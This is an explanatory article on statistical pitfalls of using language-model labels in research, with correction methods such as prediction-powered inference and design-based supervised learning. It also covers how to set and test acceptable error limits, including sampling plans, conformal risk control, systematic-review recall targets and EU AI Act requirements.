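Yue and Vance recommend a check that does detect such errors. It uses only the items that people labelled negative, and measures whether the model's false-positive rate changes with the variable under study. Haiku's rate rose by about one point with each level of replies, while a single human rater's barely changed. Anyone with a sample of human labels can run this check, though with a small sample it will detect only large distortions.

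### How often are the conclusions wrong?

The largest test of this problem, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, September 2025), used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers labelled the texts with 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, using at least five prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels.

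They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. A typical one was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test at the 5% significance level, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from a model's labels as wrong if only one of the two sets of labels gave a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

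| Labeller | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. In 100 comparisons of each kind, GPT-4o's labels would produce about 26 false differences, miss 32 real ones and reverse the direction of 4 others. That makes 62 wrong conclusions out of 200, or 31%. In a field where most hypotheses are false, the 26% rate of false differences would matter more than the 31% average.

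Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the evidence has hardly changed. The result from human labels is also an estimate, and it could change with another sample of texts. Baumann and colleagues checked how much this uncertainty mattered and found their estimates largely stable. However, they had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the labelling may have been easier than in ordinary research.

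The models' labels also gave poor estimates of the size of a difference. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was wrong by 40% on average.

### What predicted the wrong conclusions

Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the risk of a false difference came close to 70%. The overall risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

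Baumann and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether there was a significant difference to find accounted for 57% of the variation the model explained, the task for 21%, the distance to the significance threshold for 10%, and how well the labels matched the human ones, measured by F1, for 8%. Prompt style accounted for less than 1%. Together, the factors explained only 15% of the total variation, so knowing them all would still give a researcher little idea whether a particular conclusion was wrong.

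More accurate labels made wrong conclusions less common but did not reliably prevent them. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The models were also no safer to use on tasks where human labellers agreed with one another.

A dishonest researcher can also get almost any result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still have produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses that had none. An honest researcher can choose one of these combinations by accident, because small changes to the model or prompt can have large effects. In tests by Camuffo and colleagues, changes in wording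 or model shifted labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results, and reporting the results from every combination. A conclusion that holds for all of them is more convincing, although models that share a bias can all make the same error.

### Are newer models safer?

Studies from 2026 show that the problem persists. Haiku 5.5, which is much newer than any model in the 2025 study, distorted the trend in toxic comments, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 distorted it even more. The 2026 studies test different models on far fewer questions, so they don't show whether the 31% has fallen.

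Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open models. One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, in which human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on the quality of pupils' essays. Scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to the original.

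The other study examined whether Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The human labels showed that it does. Some models' labels gave the same result, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result. Deciding whom a news item implicitly credits takes interpretation, and the models seem to have interpreted the task differently.

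AI labels can also reduce bias if the method they replace is worse. American researchers who don't know voters' race often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. BISG tends to classify minority residents of wealthy areas as White, which makes racial gaps look too small. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared several methods and found that language-model labels gave the most accurate estimates of racial gaps for outcomes tied to geography. BIRDiE, a statistical method designed to estimate such gaps, was the most accurate for party registration.

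More accurate predictions of race can still produce worse estimates of the gaps between groups. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), researchers recalibrated BISG against people's self-reported race and then added answers from a language model. The added answers made the predictions of race more accurate, but the estimated gaps between White and Black voters in party registration and age were further from the truth than with the original BISG. Recalibration increased the bias even without a language model, so the model's answers were not the only cause.

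### Correcting with a random sample

A researcher can correct an estimate without knowing why the model goes wrong. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, needs only human labels for a random sample of the documents:

estimate = mean of the model's labels for all documents + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. In a random sample of 500 documents from the archive, readers would find on average 5 relevant documents that the model had missed and 22.5 irrelevant ones that it had marked relevant. On average, a reader's label minus the model's is (5 − 22.5) / 500, or −3.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 13.5% gives 10%.

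PPI and the 500 human labels alone both give estimates that are right on average, but PPI can give a narrower margin of error. This is because human labels vary a good deal from one document to the next, while the difference between the human and model labels is zero for 94.5% of documents. If the archive is a sample from a larger collection, the 95% margins are as follows.

| Method | Calculation | Margin in points |
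|---|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 1.96 × √(0.0900 / 500) | ±2.6 |
| PPI | 1.96 × √(0.0538 / 500 + 0.1168 / 10,000) | ±2.1 |

Here 0.0900 is the variance of the human labels, 0.0538 is the variance of the differences, and 0.1168 is the variance of the model's labels. A margin of ±2.1 points would take about 755 human labels without the model's, so using the model's labels narrows the margin as much as adding about 255 human labels would.

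The gain depends on the model's accuracy. If the model mislabelled much more than 9% of this archive, PPI would usually give a wider margin of error than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this loss by giving the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

### Learning from the sample

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), developed by Naoki Egami and others, uses the human labels twice. It first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the document. It then corrects those predictions. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the general formula, which for a document in the human-labelled sample is

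corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Every other document keeps its prediction. The simplest prediction for a document in the archive is the share of its group that is relevant, which is 0.667 for marked documents and 0.012 for unmarked ones. If each document has a 5% chance of selection, a marked document that a reader finds irrelevant gets a corrected label of 0.667 − 0.667 / 0.05 = −12.7, and one that the reader finds relevant gets 7.3. These numbers are meaningless for a single document, but their average over the archive is right. The researcher can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for instance to compare departments or years.

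With 500 human labels, the margin of error is now about ±1.8 points. DSL does better than basic PPI here because it accounts from the start for a third of the marked documents being irrelevant, which leaves less to correct.

The formula divides by the chance of selection because each checked document stands for others that nobody checked. A document with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 documents. A researcher may check doubtful documents more often than others, as long as every document has a known chance of selection above zero. If readers checked only documents that the model had marked, they would never find the ones it had missed, and the estimate would settle at 9%, however many they read.

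Labelling only a convenient sample, such as short or obvious texts, causes the same kind of problem, because readers learn nothing about the model's errors on the hard ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) also advises keeping the human-labelled texts out of the prompt, because including them would make the model's errors look rarer than they are.

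### How much does correction gain?

Researchers disagree about whether these methods are worth using instead of analysing the human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. When they added human labels to the model's labels without a correction, the false-difference rate was still at least 30%. Using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of around 10%. DSL also reduced the rate substantially, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the intended 5%.

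However, the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that correction reduces false positives but misses more real effects.

Uncorrected analyses find more differences than corrected ones partly because they overstate their own precision, so comparing the two makes corrections look a little worse than they are. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) gives an example from a study of more than 200,000 speeches on immigration in the US Congress, in which a classifier with about 65% accuracy had labelled the speeches' tone. Treating the labels as correct gave a standard error of 0.003 for the difference between the parties, compared with 0.020 after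 correction. The uncorrected labels also exaggerated the difference. When a small effect disappears after correction, there may never have been much evidence for it.

A fairer test compares correction with using the same human labels alone. Wang and Li ran this test with newer models on three datasets. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when they used labels from Claude Sonnet 5 to estimate differences between groups in two of the datasets.

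| Method | Hate speech, 300 comments labelled by people | Protests, 450 events labelled by people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model labels, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| PPI | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| DSL | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| PPI with probabilities | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| DSL with probabilities | 4.66 | 4.09 |

DSL did better than human labels alone with all three models on all three datasets. Its advantage in the table is roughly equal to having 18% more human labels for hate speech and 48% more for protests. Basic PPI did slightly worse than human labels alone in both cases.

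The last two rows use the probability the model gave each category instead of only its final label. A comment with a 51% probability of being hate speech gets the same label as one with a 99% probability, but people are more likely to disagree with the label on the 51% comment. Using the probabilities reduced errors in all nine comparisons, by 3–21% for PPI and 1–4% for DSL. DSL gained less, probably because it already estimates how reliable the model's labels are. Without human labels to correct them, the probabilities did better than plain labels in only five of the nine comparisons.

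For protests, the uncorrected labels did best because their bias happened to be smaller than the random error from having only 450 human labels. A researcher couldn't know this without checking some labels, and collecting more events would reduce the random error but not the bias.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Baumann and colleagues counted significant and non-significant results, while Wang and Li measured how far estimates were from the truth. Many of the datasets in the 2025 study were also so small that 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of one, and a model can add little when people have already labelled most of the texts. Correction helps more when there are many unlabelled documents and the model is fairly accurate, but the gains Wang and Li found are modest. A researcher who can afford a few hundred more human labels may do just as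 well by collecting them.

Choosing more carefully which documents people label can also help. Yue and Vance developed a system called Threadsafe that favours the comments that affect the result most and are hardest to predict. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its margins of error were a quarter narrower than DSL's. It was also more reliable with small samples. In some simulated cases, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 79% of the time with DSL and 55% with PPI++. DSL and PPI++ chose comments uniformly at random, and when a few comments matter much more than the rest, a small random sample can easily miss them.

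### When the human labels are wrong or missing

These corrections recover what the human labellers would have found if they had read everything, and the labellers may be wrong. If 10% of the archive's documents are relevant, and its readers overlook a tenth of those but make no other mistakes, a perfect correction gives 9%.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to a common arrangement in which ordinary labellers label a random sample and an expert rules on some of it. In the archive, two readers might label 500 documents and an expert might rule on 125 of them. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the readers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In tests, its typical error was 10–17% lower than when DSL used the expert's decisions alone, about the same improvement as adding 23–45% more expert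 decisions. The expert can concentrate on cases where the readers disagree, but must also see some where they agree, because two readers can make the same mistake.

Nakamura's method needs no expert if several people label each text and their mistakes don't depend on the text's content. The second condition is hard to meet, since difficult texts usually cause more mistakes than easy ones.

When researchers have no reliable labels, they can use the method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026), which combines three or more imperfect labels for each text. These labels can come from different models. If the models make their mistakes independently, researchers can estimate how accurate each one is from how often they agree. For example, if two models usually agree and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably the least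 accurate.

Models often share mistakes. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged too many comments containing "you" as toxic. If three of them mislabel a friendly reply in this way, their agreement looks like evidence that they are right. Egami and Shin's method can allow for shared mistakes, but only if the analysis includes the feature that misleads the models, such as the number of times a comment contains "you". They suggest using numerical summaries of each text to capture such features, choosing models from different families and varying the prompts. With more than three labels per text, researchers can also test whether the mistakes look independent. If they can obtain even a few reliable human labels, they can combine the method with DSL.

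## How is an acceptable error level set and tested?

A random sample of human labels can correct a total or a comparison, but not the individual outputs that people act on. Anyone who uses individual outputs has to decide how many wrong ones to accept. An acceptable error level is the highest rate of a stated kind of error at which people may use an output for a stated purpose.

An error limit given as a percentage is unclear unless it says what the percentage is of. Suppose a lawyer says that a document sorter may miss "no more than 2%". The sorter in the archive of 10,000 documents missed 100 relevant ones, which is 10% of the relevant documents, 1.2% of those it left unmarked and 1% of the whole archive. It exceeds the limit by the first measure but meets it by the other two.

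The limit also has to specify which cases it covers. The program that misjudged 30% of the letters about children would have met a 5% limit on all referral letters. The limit has to specify the use too, because a historian browsing the archive can tolerate far more misses than a lawyer who must disclose every relevant file. A complete version might read: "When lawyers use the sorter to decide what to disclose, it may miss at most 5% of the relevant typed letters and at most 5% of the relevant handwritten ones."

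### A limit based on costs

Let p be the probability that a document is relevant. Opening it wastes effort if it turns out to be irrelevant, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it closed has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Opening it is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A reader should open any group in which more than 10% of the documents are relevant, and can leave the rest. In the archive, 67% of the marked documents are relevant, so the reader should open them and can leave the unmarked ones, of which only 1.2% are relevant. The rule for when to check an output comes from the same kind of comparison.

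This method ties the limit to harm, and people who disagree with the limit can say which estimate of harm they think is wrong. But the result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that ratio is often a guess. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, and all 8,650 unmarked documents become worth reading. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* notes that people who review medical research generally consider missing a study worse than wrongly including one. That isn't precise enough to set a threshold, which would be 17% if a miss were five times as bad and 2% if it were fifty times as bad.

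The probabilities should come from measured frequencies, not from the model's stated confidence. Even a measured average can mislead, because it can hide a group of documents with a higher rate. If the unmarked documents include 200 handwritten letters and 30 of them are relevant, each letter has a 15% chance of being relevant. That is above even the 10% threshold, so somebody should open them.

### A limit based on human performance

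When an AI system takes over work that people already do, the obvious standard is their performance. Testers usually allow the system to be slightly worse, by a *non-inferiority margin*, because it is cheaper or faster. Suppose people get 6% of cases wrong and the margin is two percentage points. The system passes if testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is less than two points above theirs. If the system also got 6% wrong, it would pass a test with 1,000 cases for the people and a separate 1,000 for the system. It would fail with 500 each, because the uncertainty would be about 2.5 points, which is more than the margin.

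This comparison needs reference answers, and for many judgements, such as how supportive a message is, there are none. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human labeller in turn:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The tester sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
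3. The model beats that person if it does at least as well, after an allowance called ε (epsilon) for the cost of human work.
4. The tester repeats this for every person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that on 100 items the person agrees better with the others 15 times, the model does so 10 times, and they tie on the other 75. The person is ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε at 0.2, the person's lead is three standard errors below the allowance, so the model wins. With ε at 0.1, the lead is one standard error below, so the model doesn't win. The same result would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. That makes sense if cost is the only concern, but expert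 tasks are often the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models, all now old, passed with some version of the prompt. Results could differ between parts of the same task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry, so a hospital would need a separate error limit for each type of feature.

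A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need the same people to label every item. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the three labels agree before and after the swap. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement must stay below 0.44 after the swap, which means agreement must stay above 0.56.

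Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used whichever prompt worked best. The second figure is somewhat generous, because a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. One image dataset also had reference answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

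Both tests become unreliable when people disagree a lot. In the older test, disagreement among the remaining people makes the comparison noisy, so even a good model tends to fail. In the newer one, disagreement widens the margin, so a useless model can pass. If human agreement is only 0.05, the margin is 0.095, and labels chosen at random can't lower agreement by that much. Omar and colleagues found that random labels began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

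Human performance may also be a poor standard. A program that missed half of all rare cancerous cells in blood images would have done as well as the students who searched for them. Checking whether a program agrees with people also can't reveal mistakes that both make. A comparison with human performance can show that switching to AI won't lead to many more errors, but an organisation still has to ask whether the existing error rate was acceptable.

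### A limit based on the conclusion

Researchers can work backwards from a finding. They raise the assumed error until the finding changes, then set the limit below that point.

The sorter marked 22% of the documents in the first department and 13.5% in the second, which suggests that the first has more relevant ones. The true share in the second is 10%. The researcher might know that the sorter finds 90% of the relevant documents in the first department, but not have measured its false marks there. The table shows what true share the 22% would correspond to at different rates of false marks.

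| Irrelevant documents wrongly marked in the first department | True share relevant | Difference from the second department |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20.0% | +10.0 points |
| 8% | 17.1% | +7.1 points |
| 10% | 15.0% | +5.0 points |
| 12% | 12.8% | +2.8 points |
| 14.4% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 16% | 8.1% | −1.9 points |

The difference disappears at a false-mark rate of about 14.4%. With 5,000 documents from each department, it stops being statistically significant at about 12.8%. A limit of 10% would therefore be enough to support the conclusion that the departments differ, but not the claim that the gap is ten points.

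Fang and colleagues recommend setting the error limit before labelling begins and basing it on what the labels are for, such as a reliable comparison of groups, rather than on a customary benchmark score. A researcher who picks the limit after seeing the result may be tempted to choose one that the labels happen to meet. Basing the limit on the labels' purpose can also spare researchers from chasing accuracy they don't need. However, the limit applies only to the finding it was calculated for, so another researcher who uses the same labels to compare years instead of departments needs a new one. The calculation also covers only the error patterns that somebody thought to vary, and nobody studying toxic comments would have thought to vary the effect of the word "you".

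Which of the three methods to use depends mainly on what the user knows. Costs suit decisions that an organisation makes thousands of times, and human performance suits work that people already do reasonably well. The conclusion is the best guide when the labels serve a single analysis.

### How many outputs to check

To test whether a system meets its limit, a tester checks every output in a random sample from the cases the limit covers. A system that makes errors can still produce a sample without any. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance that 299 random outputs were all correct would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and at any higher error rate the chance would be smaller. Finding no errors in 299 outputs therefore supports "below 1%" with 95% confidence. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with the result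 at that confidence level.

When the sample does contain errors, its error rate is too optimistic to serve as a guarantee. Three errors in 200 outputs is 1.5%, but a system with a higher error rate could easily have produced so few by luck. The exact binomial bound is the error rate at which a result this good, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. For three errors in 200 it is the value of p that solves

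P(at most 3 errors in 200 outputs, each wrong with probability p) = 0.05

which is about 3.8%. This result supports a limit of 4% but not one of 2%. The next table shows how many outputs a tester must check to support two common limits.

| Errors found | Outputs to check for "below 5%" | Outputs to check for "below 1%" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

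These figures assume that checkers notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, a sample of 299 in which they find none supports a limit of 1.25%, or 2% if they catch only half.

Acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to take a batch of parts, turns this into a rule fixed in advance. Evaluators check a set number of outputs and accept the system if no more than a set number are wrong. The rule can accept a system that exceeds the limit (the consumer's risk) or reject one that meets it (the producer's risk). Both plans in the table test for a limit of 1%.

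| True error rate | Passes if 299 outputs contain no errors | Passes if 773 outputs contain at most 3 errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The two plans protect users equally well when a system's error rate is at the limit. The smaller plan takes less work because it checks only 299 outputs, but almost half the time it rejects a system with an error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit.

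The 5% risk applies to one attempt. If a developer keeps drawing new samples until one passes, a system with a 1% error rate has a 23% chance of passing within five tries. Adjusting the prompt until the system passes on the same sample is worse, because the changes may fix only the cases in that sample.

### Rare and severe errors

Severe errors usually need a stricter limit than trivial ones, and a random sample may contain too few cases where they could occur. In the hospital example, 16 of 200 visit notes involved a patient who mentioned a drug allergy. To support the claim that the system omits an allergy less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 such notes without an omission. If 16 in every 200 notes qualify, finding 299 by random sampling would require going through about 3,700 notes.

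A stratified sample, which divides the cases into groups and samples each separately, is much quicker. The tester could search the visit transcripts for allergies, check 299 notes from the visits that mention one, and check a smaller number of the others. To estimate the error rate for all notes, the tester then has to weight each group by its share of the total. If 2% of the allergy notes and 0.5% of the rest contain a serious error, and allergy notes are 8% of the total, the overall rate is 0.08 × 2% + 0.92 × 0.5% = 0.62%. The other group needs some checking too because the search can miss cases, for instance a patient who says only that penicillin "brings me out in a rash".

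Stratifying doesn't help when an error is rare even among the cases where it could occur. To support a limit of one error in 10,000 outputs, testers would have to check nearly 30,000 and find no errors. In practice, they have to look for such errors with deliberately difficult cases, which can show that a problem exists but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Answering only some cases

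A system that exceeds its error limit overall may still meet it on the cases where it is most confident, and people can handle the rest. The table gives invented results for 999 test questions. The system answers a question only if its confidence is at or above the threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Answered wrongly | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 999 | 100 | 10.0% |
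| 70% | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 650 | 19 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 97% | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |

A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers but more work for people, which is worthwhile only if right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Even in this example, the last row is worse than the one before it because the system gives very high confidence scores to a few wrong answers.

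Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ (lambda) that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss for each test case that can't go up when λ does. Here λ is the confidence threshold, and the loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or passes the question to a person. For n test cases and a limit α (alpha), the method picks the lowest λ for which

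(total loss on the test cases + largest possible loss on one case) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra loss in the formula stands for the new case, which might have the worst possible outcome. With 999 test questions and a limit of 2%, the condition is (wrong answers + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.02, which allows up to 19 wrong answers. Of the thresholds in the table, the method would give 80%. The system would then answer about 65% of new questions, and a new question would have at most a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer.

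That 2% is a share of all questions, and 2.9% of the questions the system answered were wrong. The basic method can't guarantee a limit on the error rate among answered questions, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises, as it did between 90% and 97%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise with λ, the method may miss its target by almost any amount.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all possible test sets, so a single test set may give a threshold that is too low or too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the program missed 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many single splits came out above 10%. Somebody who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold meets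 the limit can use the exact binomial bound on fresh cases. For 999 questions and a limit of 2%, this allows 12 wrong answers instead of 19.

The method requires the test cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had been shuffled together. This is often not true in ordinary use. Suppose that at the chosen threshold the system wrongly answers 1% of easy questions and 11% of hard ones. If a tenth of the test questions were hard, the overall error rate is 2%. If the system then moves to an office where four in ten questions are hard, the rate rises to 5%, and the method does not detect the change. Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the overall rate, and the error rate on hard questions is still 11%.

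*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that aren't exchangeable. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average loss in the worst cases rather than over all cases, but still needs exchangeable data and a loss that doesn't rise with λ. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard method leaves part of its permitted error unused, and gives a way to use it.

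### Recall targets in evidence reviews

Systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical or scientific question, are a good example of how error limits are used. Reviewers may read thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few dozen studies, and many now let AI do some of the sorting. They usually express the limit as a target recall, the share of relevant studies that the search must find. According to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), most rules for when to stop screening aim for a target recall, and parties to a lawsuit have to meet one when they search documents for disclosure.

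The field of evidence synthesis has not agreed on an accuracy target for AI. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people with an interest in the subject, and the figures for the recall a search should reach were between 85% and 95%. In 2025 Cochrane, a large producer of medical reviews, was still "exploring acceptable AI accuracy standards" with its partner organisations. Individual review teams therefore have to agree on their own target.

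Showing that a system meets the target is harder than choosing the target, because each review contains so few eligible studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models, now old, on five reviews of 485 to 3,966 records each. In screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90–100% of the eligible studies and cut the reading by 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading by up to 99% but found only 77–89% of the eligible studies.

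The five reviews had only 20 to 70 eligible studies each. If a model finds all of 20 eligible studies, we can be 95% confident only that its recall on similar studies is above 86%. If it finds 18 of 20, that figure falls to 72%. Supporting a 95% recall target takes at least 59 eligible studies with no misses. The intervals in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* are therefore wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 94%, but its interval ran from 81% to 98%, so the test could neither confirm nor rule out that it met a 95% target.

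Measured recall can also be too high, because it doesn't count relevant studies that every method missed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers compared four methods of screening 1,131 records and read the full text of every record that at least one method kept. None of the four kept the other 209. A later run with GPT-5.4 picked out 13 of those 209, and on a second look, two of the 13 deserved a full reading.

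A random sample of rejected records gives a better idea of what is missing. In the archive, the sorter found 900 relevant documents and left 8,650 unmarked. For its recall to be at least 95%, no more than 47 of the unmarked documents can be relevant. A random sample of about 550 of them would support that if it contained no relevant documents. The sorter actually missed 100, so a reader would find an average of six in a sample of that size, and the sorter would almost certainly fail the test.

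*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that a team start cautiously by trying the model on 50 to 100 studies and comparing it with an older statistical classifier and with a rule that excludes everything. The team would then automate only the decisions on which repeated judgements are unanimous, send the rest to people, and check a sample of the automated decisions. The pilot can reveal a model that fails badly, but it is too small to test recall. One of the five reviews above had 24 eligible studies among 3,147 records, so 100 random records would contain about one eligible study.

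*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* questions the use of a fixed recall target, which can force a team to keep reading when further studies wouldn't change the answer. The proposed method bases the limit on the conclusion instead, stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand. This can save a lot of reading when the early studies agree, but its safety depends on the missing studies resembling those already found. A review that also serves as a catalogue of the research still needs high recall.

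### Who sets the limit, and when to test again

The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025), from Cochrane and three similar organisations, makes the people who write an evidence review responsible for it, including the decision to use AI.

The EU AI Act will soon require some developers to set error limits, but it doesn't specify a minimum accuracy. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it.

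Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the company that supplies a system must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It must also reduce the remaining risk until that risk is "judged to be acceptable", and the company itself is mainly responsible for that judgement. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. An employer who buys the software can use this information to decide whether the declared accuracy is good enough for the job.

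These rules do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, a 2026 change to the law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A European standard on accuracy is also in preparation. The project started on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as covering terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it is unlikely to specify which error rate a hospital or a bank should accept.

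A test result applies to the system, cases and use that the tester examined, so a change in any of them is a reason to test again. Some changes are easy to miss. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may alter a model that runs on their own servers without announcing it. The mix of cases can also shift, for example when an office starts to receive more handwritten letters. Periodic random checks can catch both kinds of change, and the AI Act will require regular reviews of high-risk systems for as long as they are in use.

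hamel.dev advises engineers to read 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change and to rerun a standing set of test cases, to which they add each new failure they confirm. These checks are good at catching a change that has broken something. They can't replace the original test, because even 50 outputs without an error support only a rate below about 6%, and a standing set made up of known failures doesn't represent ordinary use. To claim that a changed system still meets a 1% limit, somebody has to draw a new random sample and check at least 299 outputs again.

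## What happened when the UK government tested AI tools that sort consultation responses?

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample of the answers to each question, list the recurring themes, then read every answer and record which themes it mentions.

Two government teams have built AI tools to sort consultation responses and published tests of them. The Incubator for AI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). With both tools, a language model proposes themes, people revise the list, and the model assigns the approved themes to each response.

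According to DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, the model sorts answers by whether they agree with the proposal, looks for themes in batches of answers, merges duplicates and rewords any theme that takes a side. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce "freedom of choice" as a theme. Officials then see the proposed themes, along with a longer list from before the final merge and some example answers. They can merge, split, add or reword themes.

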